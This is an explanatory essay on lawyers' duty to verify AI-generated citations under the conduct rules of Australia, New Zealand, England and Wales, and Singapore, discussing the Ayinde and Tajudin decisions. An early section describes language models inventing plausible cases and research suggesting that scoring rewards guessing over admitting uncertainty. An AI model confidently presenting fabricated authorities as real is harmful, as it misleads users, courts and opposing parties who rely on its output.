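# Why lawyers must verify AI-generated citations: the duty to the court in Australia, New Zealand, England and Wales, and Singapore

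## Invented cases in court filings, and who makes the rules for lawyers

Courts in Australia, New Zealand, England and Wales, and Singapore expect lawyers to check any AI-generated material in court documents. This expectation arose because generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text by predicting likely words, sometimes produces references to cases that don't exist, and lawyers have included those references in court filings.

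In a London housing dispute, a barrister's written grounds relied on a case called *R (on the application of El Gendi) v Camden LBC* [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin). In *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a judgment on two matters of actual or suspected AI use, the High Court of Justice found that no such case exists. The citation number belongs to a real judgment about a charity's liability to pay business rates.

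### How a language model invents a case

The El Gendi reference looks right to anyone who knows how English citations work. The year comes first, EWHC stands for the High Court of England and Wales, 2435 is the judgment's number for that year, and "Admin" means the Administrative Court, which hears challenges to public bodies. Camden is a London council, and councils are the usual defendants in homelessness cases.

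We should expect a large language model, the kind of program inside ChatGPT, to produce citations that look right but refer to no real case. Developers run the program over an enormous amount of text and adjust it until it predicts well which word, or part of a word, comes next. To answer a question, the program computes how probable each possible next word is, given everything so far, adds one of the likelier words, and repeats. The Courts of New Zealand's *Guidelines for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Courts and Tribunals* (2023) compare this to Google's search autocomplete, run over and over.

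No step in that loop looks up a case. A request for authority on emergency housing produces text that looks like such authority, whether or not a real case fits. The High Court hands down thousands of numbered judgments a year, so an invented number of plausible size will often match a real one. That would explain why the number given for El Gendi belongs to a business-rates case.

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, summarises work by Kalai and colleagues, who trace part of the problem to the way developers score models. They argue that the tests reward guessing, because a model that always answers outscores one that sometimes outputs "I don't know". In a legal filing, a wrong citation is worse than a missing one, because a wrong citation can reach a judge, while a missing one only means the lawyer has to search again.

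*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation. It reduces a language model to a single attention head, the component that weighs earlier words when the program predicts the next one, and applies it to a stylised version of *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous. This toy model produces sound legal text, then switches to an invented case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, because the prompt contains an unsettled legal question. It is plausible that models are most likely to invent cases where there is little precedent. But the researchers chose the numbers that represent "correct" and "false" content, so the switch shows that a simplified system can behave this way but is little evidence of how often real ones do.

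Some legal publishers sell tools that do search, using a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a database of real cases and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which then writes an answer. The model still writes by predicting text. The search may return a case on a neighbouring point, the answer may overstate what the case decided, and the model may write an answer even when the database holds nothing relevant. Varun Magesh and colleagues found errors in 17% to 33% of answers from such tools, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Demir mentions filings that came before a US federal court in October 2026, whose author had relied on a Westlaw AI tool for statements of law and admitted not checking them.

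### Fabricated, misquoted and unsupported

A fabricated citation refers to a case, statute or quotation that does not exist. If the source is real and only the quoted words are invented, lawyers call the error a false quotation. An unsupported citation refers to a real source that does not say what the writer cites it for.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, the French researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions on the problem, sorts its entries in roughly this way. Its entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. An analysis on Social Science Space of incidents from May 2023 to mid-December 2025 found that fabrication was the most common type, and that misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. Using the database in October 2026, Demir counted 933 matters out of 2,203 (42%) in which someone cited a real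 authority for a proposition it does not support.

The types differ in how easily a reader can catch them. A search for the name "El Gendi" finds nothing, which is enough to show that the case is invented, but a reader who checked only that the number existed would have found a real judgment and might have stopped there. An unsupported citation passes both searches because the case exists under the right name and number, so somebody has to read the case to catch the error. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a related problem, the real case that a later court has overturned or set aside.

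### How common the problem is

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin started the database in April 2025 and that it held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. About 60% of them, 1,390, date from 2026, but the quarterly count has fallen during the year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end near 200. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline. Delay may also explain some of it, since he finds decisions through referrals and searches, and the newest ones probably take a while to reach him.

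People who keep such lists disagree about how serious the problem is. Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. Lee (2026), a barrister who expected better technology to have dealt with the problem by now, says in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that it is still a significant issue. Nobody knows how many filings involve AI or how many invented cases have gone unnoticed, so neither list can be used to calculate a rate or settle the disagreement. The database also leaves out matters that never reached a written decision, and it includes some in which a party alleged AI use but the court did not confirm it.

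Most of the people responsible were not lawyers. Hicks puts the number of matters involving licensed lawyers at more than 800, which is a little over a third of the total, and most of the rest involve people representing themselves. The split varies by country:

- In the United States, Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 885 entries for self-represented people and 587 for lawyers in October 2026.
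- In the United Kingdom, Lee's collection of 100 confirmed, suspected or disputed incidents divides into 64% self-represented, 18% lawyers or law-firm teams, and 18% mixed or unclear.

Lee cautions that his percentages describe a collection of cases and do not measure which group errs more. The lawyers' share is the relevant one for a study of professional duties, because conduct rules bind only lawyers. The United States accounted for 1,492 of the database's 2,184 entries in mid-October. Charlotin attributes that partly to easier access to American court records, so low numbers elsewhere are weak evidence that the problem is small there.

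### Precedent and officers of the court

All four jurisdictions inherited the English common law, in which judges build much of the law case by case. A court's decision on a point of law is a precedent that lower courts in the same hierarchy must follow and courts elsewhere may find persuasive. A lawyer who cites a case is therefore making a claim about what the law is and telling the judge where to find it. The supposed El Gendi decision treated a council's failure to house someone during a review as a breach of statutory duty, but the Housing Act 1996 provides only that a council "may" do so. A judge who accepted the decision would have treated a power as a duty because of an invented case.

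Judges in these systems also depend on the lawyers. Each side finds and presents the authorities that help it, and the judge, who has limited time and often no research staff, decides between the two presentations. The judges in *Ayinde* repeated a colleague's point that the system works only if a court can take the integrity of the lawyers before it for granted. Even when somebody catches a false citation, the other side and the court have spent hours searching for it.

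Lawyers are answerable for this as officers of the court, a status that makes them responsible to the court as well as to their clients. New Zealand's conduct rules give lawyers an overriding duty as officers of the court. In England and Wales, the Solicitors Act 1974 makes solicitors officers of the court, and barristers owe the court a duty under their own code. The status can work against the client. For example, an advocate who knows of a decision that damages the client's case must tell the judge about it. The Law Society of Tasmania quotes Justice McHugh of the High Court of Australia, who doubted that the common law required members of any other profession to act against the interests of the person they serve.

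### Who writes the rules, and under what authority

A lawyer's duties come partly from judges and partly from conduct rules, which are binding professional rules that lawyers can be disciplined for breaking. The table lists the main instruments.

| Jurisdiction | Regulators | Rules for solicitors | Rules for barristers | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: New South Wales, Victoria and Western Australia | State bodies, among them the Law Society of NSW, the Victorian Legal Services Board and Commissioner, and the Legal Practice Board of Western Australia | Legal Profession Uniform Law Australian Solicitors' Conduct Rules 2015 | Legal Profession Uniform Conduct (Barristers) Rules 2015 | Legal Profession Uniform Law |
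| New Zealand | New Zealand Law Society | Lawyers and Conveyancers Act (Lawyers: Conduct and Client Care) Rules 2008 | The same rules | Lawyers and Conveyancers Act 2006 |
| England and Wales | Solicitors Regulation Authority; Bar Standards Board | SRA Code of Conduct for Solicitors | Code of Conduct in the Bar Standards Board Handbook | Legal Services Act 2007; for solicitors also the Solicitors Act 1974 |
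| Singapore | Law Society of Singapore, with disciplinary powers also in the Supreme Court | Legal Profession (Professional Conduct) Rules 2015 | The same rules | Legal Profession Act 1966 |

Australia has the most complicated arrangement, because each state and territory regulates its own lawyers. The Law Council of Australia, the national body for the profession, drafts model rules for solicitors with the state and territory law societies and bar associations. Each state or territory then makes its own version under its own legislation, and the wording can vary. The Australian Bar Association develops the model rules for barristers, according to the NSW Bar Association's *Barristers Rules*.

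Three states have gone further and share a single statute, the Legal Profession Uniform Law. It is a schedule to a Victorian Act, and the other two states apply it through their own Acts. New South Wales and Victoria adopted it on 1 July 2015 and Western Australia on 1 July 2022, according to the Law Society of Western Australia's *The Legislation*. The Legal Services Council and a Commissioner oversee the scheme. The three states have about 75% of Australia's legal profession, according to the Legal Practice Board of Western Australia's *Uniform Law in Western Australia video package released* (2025).

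Elsewhere in Australia, the rules are separate from the uniform ones but similar to them. The Australian Capital Territory reissued its solicitors' rules in December 2025 as the Law Society of the ACT's *Legal Profession (Solicitors) Conduct Rules 2025 (No 2)* (2025). South Australia has a single set of rules, the *South Australian Legal Practitioners Conduct Rules* (2026), which covers all lawyers, including those who practise only as barristers.

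In England and Wales, the legal profession is divided into solicitors and barristers. Solicitors deal directly with clients and prepare their cases. Barristers are specialist advocates who mostly take instructions from solicitors, and they have a separate regulator and code of conduct. Both codes can therefore apply to one court document. In the El Gendi matter, for example, a barrister drafted and signed the grounds, and a law centre headed by a solicitor represented the client. New Zealand and Singapore each have a single profession with one set of conduct rules for all lawyers, including those who choose to work only as advocates.

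### The claim that checking is paramount

Most of these instruments predate ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022. New Zealand's rules date from 2008, and Singapore's and the Australian uniform rules from 2015. Courts and regulators have applied the existing rules to AI. New Zealand's judges base their instruction to check AI output on the 2006 Act and the 2008 rules. Regulators in the three Uniform Law states issued a joint statement on AI in December 2024 that relied on existing conduct rules and duties, according to the Victorian Legal Services Board + Commissioner's *AI guidance to safeguard consumers of legal services* (2024).

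The English judges went further in *Ayinde* and held that lawyers who research with AI have "a professional duty" to check the results against authoritative sources. They then set out the relevant provisions, which forbid misleading the court, require arguable submissions and competent work, and make solicitors accountable for what others do on their behalf. None of them mentions AI or verification, meaning a person's check against an authoritative source that a cited source exists, is quoted correctly and supports the point.

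Some lawyers and scholars go further and claim that checking AI output is a paramount duty, which prevails over conflicting duties such as the duty to save the client money. The claim matters in practice because checking often uses up the time that AI saves, according to the legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj. Australian conduct rules use "paramount" to describe the duty to the court and the administration of justice, so calling verification paramount means giving it the same rank.

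## What it means for the duty to the court to be paramount

In all four jurisdictions, a lawyer's duty to the court prevails when it conflicts with other duties, most often the duty to the client. The codes differ in their wording and, more importantly, in whether the ranking appears in a statute, in a binding rule or only in an introduction.

### Paramount, overriding, and the wider public interest

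The rule for Australian solicitors is the plainest. Under rule 3.1 of the Law Council of Australia's *Australian Solicitors Conduct Rules* (2026), a solicitor's duty to the court and the justice system is "paramount and prevails to the extent of inconsistency with any other duty". The Legal Services Council's *Legal Profession Uniform Law Australian Solicitors’ Conduct Rules 2015* (2015) used the same words. The Victorian Legal Services Board and Commissioner's *Corporate Lawyers Core Expectations* (2026) also applies this ranking to in-house lawyers, whose duty to the court comes before their duty to their employer.

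Victoria has also put the ranking into statute for civil cases. Section 16 of its Civil Procedure Act 2010 imposes on parties, as well as their lawyers, a "paramount duty" to the court to further the administration of justice.

Australian barristers' rules use both "paramount" and "overriding". The national rules of 2011, reproduced in Hearsay, the journal of the Bar Association of Queensland, begin with the belief that barristers owe a "paramount duty to the administration of justice". A later rule gives barristers an "overriding duty to the Court" to act with independence. The uniform barristers' rules of 2015 keep both phrases. The choice of word seems to make no practical difference, since the Law Council of Australia's commentary on the *Australian Solicitors’ Conduct Rules* (2026) quotes Lord Reid, a judge in the House of Lords, then England's final court of appeal, on the barrister's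 "overriding duty" as a statement that the duty is paramount.

Singapore's lawyers also have a "paramount duty to the court". In *Tajudin bin Gulam Rasul and another v Suriaya bte Haja Mohideen*, Tan (2025), an assistant registrar of the High Court, had to decide what to do about a lawyer who had cited an invented case. Tan found the duty in rule 4(b) of the Legal Profession (Professional Conduct) Rules 2015. On Tan's reading, lawyers must fulfil it in a way that upholds the standing of the legal system and the profession.

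New Zealand calls the duty to the court "overriding" and puts the ranking in an Act of Parliament. Section 4 of the *Lawyers and Conveyancers Act 2006* makes protecting the client's interests a fundamental obligation, subject to the lawyer's "overriding duties as an officer of the High Court". The New Zealand Law Society's *Lawyers and Conveyancers Act (Lawyers: Conduct and Client Care) Rules* (2008) repeat the ranking for every lawyer in rule 2.1 and for litigation in rule 13, which puts the duty to the court hearing the case ahead of the client's best interests. Rule 11 also requires lawyers who run their own practices to organise them in a way that meets the overriding duty to the court.

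England and Wales has the loosest text. The SRA Principles (2024), which bind solicitors, do not name a paramount duty. Where two Principles conflict, those that protect the public at large, for example by upholding the rule of law or trust in solicitors, "take precedence over an individual client's interests". Solicitors should also tell clients, where relevant, when the duty to the court will outweigh the duty to the client. But both statements appear in an introduction whose last line says it is not part of the Principles. One of the SRA's *Topic guides* calls a solicitor "first and foremost an officer of the court" but says only that the duty to the court "may" override the client's best interests. An older SRA Handbook left more to judgment, giving precedence to whichever Principle best served the public interest in the circumstances.

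The first of English barristers' ten Core Duties is to observe their duty to the court in the administration of justice. The Bar Standards Board's *Part 2: Code of Conduct* does not rank the duties, except that Core Duty 1 "overrides any other core duty" where the two are inconsistent. That exception appears in guidance, which barristers must have regard to under the Board's *Part 1: Introduction*. A barrister who departs from guidance has to show how he or she met the obligation in another way. Rule C4, which is mandatory, deals with the relationship between the duty to the court and the client's best interests. Section 188 of the Legal Services Act 2007 makes the priority binding by statute for solicitors and barristers who conduct litigation or appear in court, whose duty to the court overrides inconsistent obligations.

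### Why the court comes first

Much of the reasoning for ranking the duty to the court first comes from cases in which clients sued their own barristers. In *Rondel v Worsley* (1967), a convicted man claimed that the barrister who defended him had been negligent. The House of Lords held that barristers were immune from such claims over their work in court. In a passage the Law Council of Australia quotes in its commentary, Lord Reid said that a barrister must fearlessly raise every issue and argument that might help the client, however distasteful. But the barrister also owes an overriding duty to the court, to the profession's standards and to the public, and Lord Reid said this duty "often does lead to a conflict with his client's wishes". A barrister who feared being sued by a disappointed client would be tempted to resolve such conflicts in the client's favour.

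The High Court of Australia took the same view of immunity in *Giannarelli v Wraith* in 1988. The clients complained that their barristers had overlooked a statute that made the prosecution's evidence inadmissible. Chief Justice Mason wrote that a lawyer must perform the duty to the court even when doing so may disadvantage the client or go against the client's instructions. He expected barristers to consider the speedy and efficient administration of justice as well as the client's success, which makes speed part of the duty to the court.

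England and New Zealand have since abolished the immunity, while Australia and Singapore have kept it. The duty to the court remains paramount in all four, so its priority must rest on something other than the need to protect barristers from lawsuits.

The duty is paramount partly because judges depend on advocates. This reasoning applies closely to invented cases because, according to Tan, a judgment that rests on a fictitious decision could cause a miscarriage of justice and erode public trust in the courts.

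The client's interest can also weigh against checking citations, because a client may benefit from a false authority that nobody checks. The loss often falls on the opponent, and on later litigants if other judges follow the decision, though neither they nor the opponent agreed to the risk.

David Ipp, an Australian judge whose 1998 article the Law Council's commentary draws on, gave a legal reason. The general law imposes a lawyer's duties to the court to protect the public interest in the administration of justice. Because these duties do not come from an agreement between lawyer and client, the client cannot release the lawyer from them. By contrast, the duty of confidentiality exists for the client's benefit, so the Australian solicitors' rules allow a solicitor to disclose a client's confidential information if the client authorises it. Rule 3.1 has no exception for a client's consent.

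### Three claims inside one

The statement that checking AI output is a paramount duty contains three separate claims:

- The duty to the court outranks the client's wishes.
- Checking AI output is part of the duty to the court.
- Checking outranks cost and speed.

The codes directly support only the claim that the duty to the court outranks the duty to the client. That support is uneven, because for an English solicitor who does no litigation it consists of little more than the SRA's introduction.

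No code states that checking AI output is part of the duty to the court. Judges have made that link, but not by relying on the duty's paramount status. The guidelines of the Courts of New Zealand cite rule numbers for the overriding duty and the duty not to mislead the court, but none for the next sentence, which tells lawyers to take "all reasonable steps" to make sure that information and citations are accurate. In the *Ayinde* judgment, the High Court of Justice based the duty to check on risk, since freely available AI tools cannot do reliable legal research and their dangers are well known.

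Tan relied on the Singapore courts' guide to generative AI and on an older practice direction, which requires lawyers to file a copy of every authority they rely on. Tan inferred from that requirement that lawyers must at least make sure each authority exists.

These inferences are sensible. If the court comes first because judges rely on what advocates tell them, advocates have good reason to check what they say. But the inferences need support from a rule on honesty, competence or public confidence, because the duty to the court is too open an idea to settle the point alone. The Law Council's commentary accepts that there is no definitive list of such duties and uses Ipp's four headings: disclosure to the court, not abusing its process, not corrupting the administration of justice, and conducting cases efficiently. Checking citations could fit under disclosure, or under efficiency because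 an invented case wastes everyone's time, though neither heading names it.

The claim that checking outranks cost and speed is the weakest of the three as it stands, because it depends on the other two and also needs a standard of checking. For a submission that cites a dozen cases, a lawyer could search for each name and number to see that the case exists, read the passage that supports the point, read the whole judgment, or look for later decisions that have overtaken it. These checks take very different amounts of work. Rule 3.1 ranks duties, so it would protect whatever level of checking the duty to the court requires, but it does not set that level.

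Other sources do try to define how much checking the duty requires, and their wording varies. "All reasonable steps" in the New Zealand guidelines leaves room to consider how burdensome a step is and how much risk it removes, although elsewhere in the same guidelines lawyers "must check" AI output before using it. Tan described a professional duty "to ensure" that everything put before the court exists and is accurate, which leaves much less room. The more a standard depends on reasonableness, the more the burden of checking affects what the duty requires, before any question of ranking it against other duties arises.

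Under the Australian solicitors' rules, the duty to the court comes before every other duty, but not every part of it requires the greatest care. Rule 19.1, one of its main parts, prohibits solicitors from deceiving the court or knowingly or recklessly misleading it. A solicitor who misleads the court through simple carelessness does not break that rule, though other rules may apply.

The duty to the court also includes conducting cases efficiently, which is one of Ipp's four headings, and Mason made a similar point in *Giannarelli*. Efficiency can conflict with careful research, as when a lawyer asks to postpone a hearing in order to read every judgment cited on a minor issue. Careful research and prompt hearings both serve the court, so ranking the duty to the court above other duties does not resolve the conflict, and the lawyer has to weigh the two.

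Once a rule sets a minimum level of checking for material that goes to a court, a client cannot negotiate a lower one, because the lawyer's duty to the court takes priority over the duty to the client. Above that minimum, the lawyer can legitimately consider the client's budget.

### A client who will not pay for checking

Marilyn Warren, a former Chief Justice of Victoria quoted in the Law Council's commentary, attributed much of the tension between a lawyer's duties to the court and to the client to money. She said a client's financial requirements may influence a lawyer in ways that do not fit the proper administration of justice.

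A client has a fixed budget for a written submission. The lawyer has drafted it with an AI system, and one hour of the budget is left. The draft cites twelve cases. Finding each case and reading the relevant part takes about twenty minutes, so checking all twelve would take four hours. The client tells the lawyer to file the draft without checking it.

The lawyer's duties may not conflict at this point. Three cases might be enough to support the argument, and the lawyer can check three in the remaining hour. A shorter submission serves both the client and the court, provided the lawyer does not omit a decision they know to be against the client. The Australian rule and the English guidance for barristers rank the duties only where they are inconsistent, so the ranking would not apply here. The lawyer could also ask for a larger budget or do the extra three hours unpaid. None of the ranking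 provisions determines who should pay for the checking.

Suppose, though, that the client refuses all of this and wants the twelve cases filed that day, unchecked.

#### Australia

Rule 8.1 gives solicitors limited grounds for refusing an instruction that is foolish or meant to save money. Since 1 July 2026, it has allowed solicitors in the three Uniform Law states to accept and follow only "lawful, proper and competent instructions". The commentary explains that "competent" refers to the client's legal capacity to give instructions, so a foolish instruction can still be competent. "Lawful" and "proper" refer to the client's purpose, and saving money is a proper purpose.

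The solicitor therefore has to rely on rule 3.1 and Mason's point that contrary instructions do not displace the duty. These help only if checking is part of the duty to the court, in which case the solicitor must refuse to file unchecked citations. If the client still insists, the solicitor can end the engagement on reasonable notice, because rule 13.4.1 treats instructions that would require a breach of ethical duties as just cause. In a civil case in Victoria, the client may also be breaching the paramount duty that the Civil Procedure Act imposes on parties.

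#### New Zealand

Rule 13.3 requires lawyers to obtain and follow client instructions on significant decisions in litigation, subject to the overriding duty to the court. Checking citations is arguably the lawyer's own job and not a decision for the client, but either way, an instruction that conflicts with the duty to the court does not bind the lawyer.

Rule 3 gives the client some legitimate control over cost because it requires competent work "consistent with the terms of the retainer", the agreement that sets out what the lawyer will do. A client can agree to pay for a submission that cites only three cases, but nothing in rule 3 suggests that the client can agree to pay for one that cites twelve unchecked cases and is filed in court.

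If the client will not change the instructions, the lawyer may stop acting after reasonable notice, under rule 4.2.1(a), and must then give the client reasonable help in finding another lawyer. A lawyer may decline new instructions that "could" require a breach of professional obligations, but may end an existing retainer on this ground only if the instructions do require one.

#### England and Wales

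When a client's instruction conflicts with the duty to the court, a solicitor should explain to the client why the duty outweighs the instruction, as the introduction to the SRA Principles advises. A barrister can rely on the guidance that Core Duty 1 overrides the client's best interests. In both cases, section 188 of the Legal Services Act supports refusing the instruction, since this is litigation.

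These provisions matter less in practice than *Ayinde*, because the judges in that case treated checking as part of the duty to the court, which the codes do not do, and made no exception for cost. A solicitor or barrister can therefore point to the judgment instead of having to persuade the client that the duty includes checking.

#### Singapore

Clients have the least room to argue in Singapore, where Tan called the duty to make sure that cited material exists and is accurate "non-delegable", meaning the lawyer cannot hand it to anyone else. A client who offers to accept the risk of a mistake does not take over the duty.

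The practice direction on filing authorities also limits how much time the client can save. Whatever the client wants, the lawyer has to obtain copies of all twelve cases to file with the submission, and would find at that stage that an invented case did not exist. The remaining work, checking that each case supports the point, falls under the courts' guide to generative AI.

#### The same draft outside court

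The lawyer refuses under every code, but the reason depends on how the draft will be used. Suppose the client wants the same AI-generated text as a rough private memo, to help decide whether a claim is worth pursuing. No judge will read it, and an invented case would harm the client, who chose not to pay for checking.

Ranking the duty to the court first is much less useful when a lawyer is advising a client privately. The Law Council's commentary extends the principles behind rule 3 beyond court proceedings, and gives the example of a barrister whom a Queensland tribunal disciplined over his conduct in a mediation. But a private memo, unlike a mediation, has no opposing side that could be misled. The duty to check in *Ayinde* expressly covers advice to clients as well as court documents, but the part covering advice looks more like a duty of competent service to the client than a duty to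 the court. The passage that states the duty does not address whether a client who understands the risk could agree to go without the check.

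## When a false citation breaches the honesty rules

The rules against misleading judges are an obvious place to look for a duty to check citations, because an invented case misleads any judge who believes it is real. But most of these rules depend on what the lawyer knew or believed, and the lawyer who filed the case may also have believed it was real.

### What the rules forbid

Rule 4.1.2 of the Australian solicitors' rules, which appears in NSW legislation (2015), requires solicitors to be honest in all their dealings in legal practice. Rule 19.1, which bans deceiving the court or knowingly or recklessly misleading it, is narrower because it depends on the solicitor's state of mind. A solicitor is reckless if they know a statement may be untrue but go ahead without caring whether it is. The Queensland Law Society's *Duty to the court*, a commentary on rule 19, states that a solicitor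 who misleads the court in this way also falls short of the honesty that rule 4 requires.

Rule 19.2 also requires a solicitor to correct a misleading statement as soon as possible after becoming aware that it is misleading. Even a solicitor who cites an invented case to the court in good faith must therefore correct the error after learning that the case does not exist.

English barristers are bound by similarly worded rules. Rule C3.1 forbids them to mislead the court knowingly or recklessly, and rule C9.1 forbids them to mislead anyone else in the same way. Under the Bar Standards Board's guidance, recklessness means indifference to the truth, and an innocent error counts as a knowing one if the barrister later realises the mistake and does not correct it.

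The rule for English solicitors is not expressly limited to knowing or reckless conduct. Paragraph 1.4 of the SRA's code bars solicitors from misleading clients, courts or anyone else, including by allowing others, such as the client, to do so. *Bossing the rules* (2019), an analysis by the London law firm RPC, explains that an innocent error in court did not breach the older rules. When the SRA replaced them in November 2019, it left out the words about knowledge and recklessness. RPC argues that paragraph 1.4, on its face, now catches a solicitor who misleads the court by accident, however careful that solicitor was.

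The SRA is more lenient when it decides whom to discipline. RPC quotes its guidance that action is unlikely over a simple error that the solicitor corrects on discovering it, though the SRA also described a six-figure fine for a firm that had inadvertently sent out millions of misleading leaflets. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, which hears serious cases against solicitors, also accepts that some mistakes are not misconduct. In a case reported in Legal Futures' *“Not all mistakes are misconduct”, says SDT as it clears solicitor*, a solicitor filed a witness statement with a signature page from a different version. She admitted negligence, and the tribunal dismissed the allegation that she had misled the court.

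New Zealand's rule 13.1 gives lawyers "an absolute duty of honesty to the court" and forbids them to mislead or deceive it. Rule 10.9 also forbids conduct likely to mislead anyone "on any aspect of the lawyer's practice". In Singapore, rule 9(2)(a) of the 2015 conduct rules deals with misleading the court.

### Dishonesty and integrity

English solicitors must also act with honesty (Principle 4) and integrity (Principle 5), according to the SRA's *Annex A the new rules* (2018). Barristers must do both under Core Duty 3. The courts have given the two words different meanings.

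The test for dishonesty comes from *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017), where the UK Supreme Court held that a court must first find out what the person actually knew or believed about the facts. It then asks whether the conduct was dishonest by the standards of ordinary decent people, whether or not the person saw it that way. The belief does not have to be reasonable, but the less reasonable it is, the harder it is to accept that the person held it. A lawyer who really believes an invented case exists is therefore not dishonest in citing it.

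A court and a disciplinary tribunal can still reach different answers about the same conduct. RPC's *Dodgy disclosure but not quite dishonesty* describes a solicitor who left relevant medical history out of his own injury claim. The trial judge found him "fundamentally dishonest" under the *Ivey* test. According to Legal Futures' *SDT distinguishes its definition of dishonesty from the court's*, the disciplinary tribunal called the question finely balanced and decided that members of the public would not think him dishonest. The tribunal gave him a four-month suspension, itself suspended, whereas a finding of dishonesty would normally have ended his career.

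Integrity is a wider requirement than honesty, and the SRA's *Acting with integrity* says that solicitors can lack integrity without being dishonest. High Court judges disagreed about this in 2017, when one ruled that a lack of integrity and dishonesty were the same thing, a month after another had ruled that they were not, as Legal Futures' *Does a lack of integrity show dishonesty?* reported. The Court of Appeal settled the matter in *Wingate v Solicitors Regulation Authority* (2018). Lord Justice Jackson described integrity as adherence to the ethical standards of one's own profession, and gave the example of a barrister taking particular care not to mislead a judge.

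That example brings the English rules closer to a duty to check than any test of dishonesty could. But Jackson also warned against expecting professionals to be paragons of virtue, so it would be a stretch to say that every careless citation shows a lack of integrity.

Recklessness can lie between carelessness and dishonesty. In 2014 the High Court considered the case of Brett, a newspaper's in-house solicitor. The disciplinary tribunal had found that he knowingly let a judge be misled, but had declined to find him dishonest. The High Court ruled that the tribunal could not make the first finding without the second, though a finding of recklessness would have been inevitable, according to Counsel's *Brett v Solicitors Regulation Authority*. Blake Morgan's *Brett v Solicitors Regulation Authority* records that one of the judges said the duty includes not taking "the risk that the court might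 be misled". Brett knew he was taking that risk, because he had confidential information that made the evidence misleading. Without that context, the judge's words would cover anyone who files unchecked AI output.

### Does New Zealand's rule reach an innocent error?

Commentators disagree about what New Zealand's rule 13.1 requires. Holden, in *Jones v Family Court at Whangārei [2026] NZSC 1*, discusses a Supreme Court decision about a self-represented man who had cited invented cases, and tells lawyers that rule 13.1 requires reasonable care to ensure that statements to the court are accurate. The New Zealand Law Society, in *Lawyers are responsible for the contents of court documents*, treats rule 13.1 as a duty of honesty and warns that inadvertent AI errors put lawyers at risk under rule 3, on competence, and rule 10.9.

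The wording of rule 13.1 favours the Law Society. The rule does not mention care, and the drafters did mention it where they wanted it. Under rule 2.5, a lawyer may certify that something is true only after "appropriate steps to ensure the accuracy of the certification". Rule 13.8.1 requires similar steps before a lawyer alleges fraud in a court document. "Absolute" most naturally means that the duty of honesty has no exceptions, such as one for a client's benefit. It need not mean that a lawyer can breach the duty while saying what he or she believes to be true.

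New Zealand's ban on misleading the court can also be read strictly, as RPC reads the English rule. The ban does not include the word "knowingly", and the preface to the New Zealand Law Society's rules provides for breaches that are neither wilful nor reckless. These breaches count as unsatisfactory conduct, which is less serious than misconduct.

The decisions suggest that rule 13.1 does not cover an innocent error. In the Legal Complaints Review Officer's *CM v RG*, from 2015, a lawyer relying on his client's printouts had given the High Court a chronology that described a $666.92 invoice as a charge for interest, when it was for the cost of collecting bad debts. The review officer, an official who re-examines decisions of the Law Society's standards committees, quoted an earlier ruling that a breach of rule 13.1 needs "more than an honest error or oversight". The lawyer must know or intend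 that the court will be misled, or recklessly disregard whether the information is accurate, and there must be an element of "moral lapse". The officer found no such lapse. A review officer is not a court, and a judge could take a different view, but the rule's text also supports this reading.

New Zealand's Rule 10.9 may well cover an unintentional false citation. Its wording follows the country's consumer law, under which a trader can mislead customers without meaning to. The rule applies only if a legal submission is an "aspect of the lawyer's practice", which is uncertain, though the Law Society assumes that it is.

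A later decision based a duty to check on a different rule. In *PA v ZN* (2022), decided by the Legal Complaints Review Officer, a lawyer giving evidence for a company he and his wife owned swore that he had never acted for the opposing party. He had filed an appeal for that man 23 months earlier and withdrawn three days later. He said it had slipped his mind. The officer held that rule 13.1 did not apply, because the lawyer was a witness and not acting in the litigation. But the officer found that he had breached rule 2, the duty to uphold the rule of law and facilitate the administration of justice, because even if he had forgotten, he should have checked before swearing to something so emphatic. The decision concerned sworn evidence about the lawyer's own past, so applying it to a citation in a submission would extend it.

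A lawyer who makes enquiries gets some protection, even when asking for an order without notice to the other side, which requires "utmost candour". The New Zealand Law Society's *Disciplinary Tribunal dismisses charge in relation to duty of candour* describes a lawyer who failed to show the judge an email from the court registry in one such case. The tribunal dismissed the charge because he had made reasonable enquiries and his error was minor. By contrast, the Society's *Lawyers and Conveyancers Disciplinary Tribunal finds lack of supervision* describes a lawyer whose omissions from a without-notice application for a freezing order amounted to misconduct.

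### Ayinde: a barrister who could not explain five cases

In *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the English High Court considered two sets of false citations together and reached different conclusions about the lawyers' honesty.

Mr Ayinde wanted Haringey council to house him while it reviewed its decision that he had no priority need. His barrister, Sarah Forey, was still a pupil (a barrister in training). Her written grounds cited five cases that do not exist: El Gendi, three other supposed High Court decisions and one supposed Court of Appeal decision. The council's solicitor could not find them and asked for copies on 4 February 2025. Staff at Haringey Law Centre, which had instructed Forey, passed the request on to her several times, but she sent no copies. On 18 February the council's solicitor wrote again, saying that the cases did not exist.

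The law centre replied on 5 March with an email that Forey had drafted. Victor Amadigwe, the solicitor who ran the centre, had approved it after asking only that "I" and "me" become "we". The email described the problem as "cosmetic errors" and refused any further explanation. It offered to correct the citations before the April hearing, but nobody did.

The council then asked Mr Justice Ritchie to make the lawyers pay the costs they had caused. Forey told him that she kept copies of cases in a box and a list of what each had decided, and that she had "dragged and dropped" El Gendi from the list. He rejected this because she could not have had a copy of a case that does not exist. He could not determine whether she had used AI, but he found that she had put the cases in intentionally, "not caring whether they existed or not", which amounts to recklessness. He ordered Forey and the law centre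 to pay £2,000 each and required that they be referred to the regulators.

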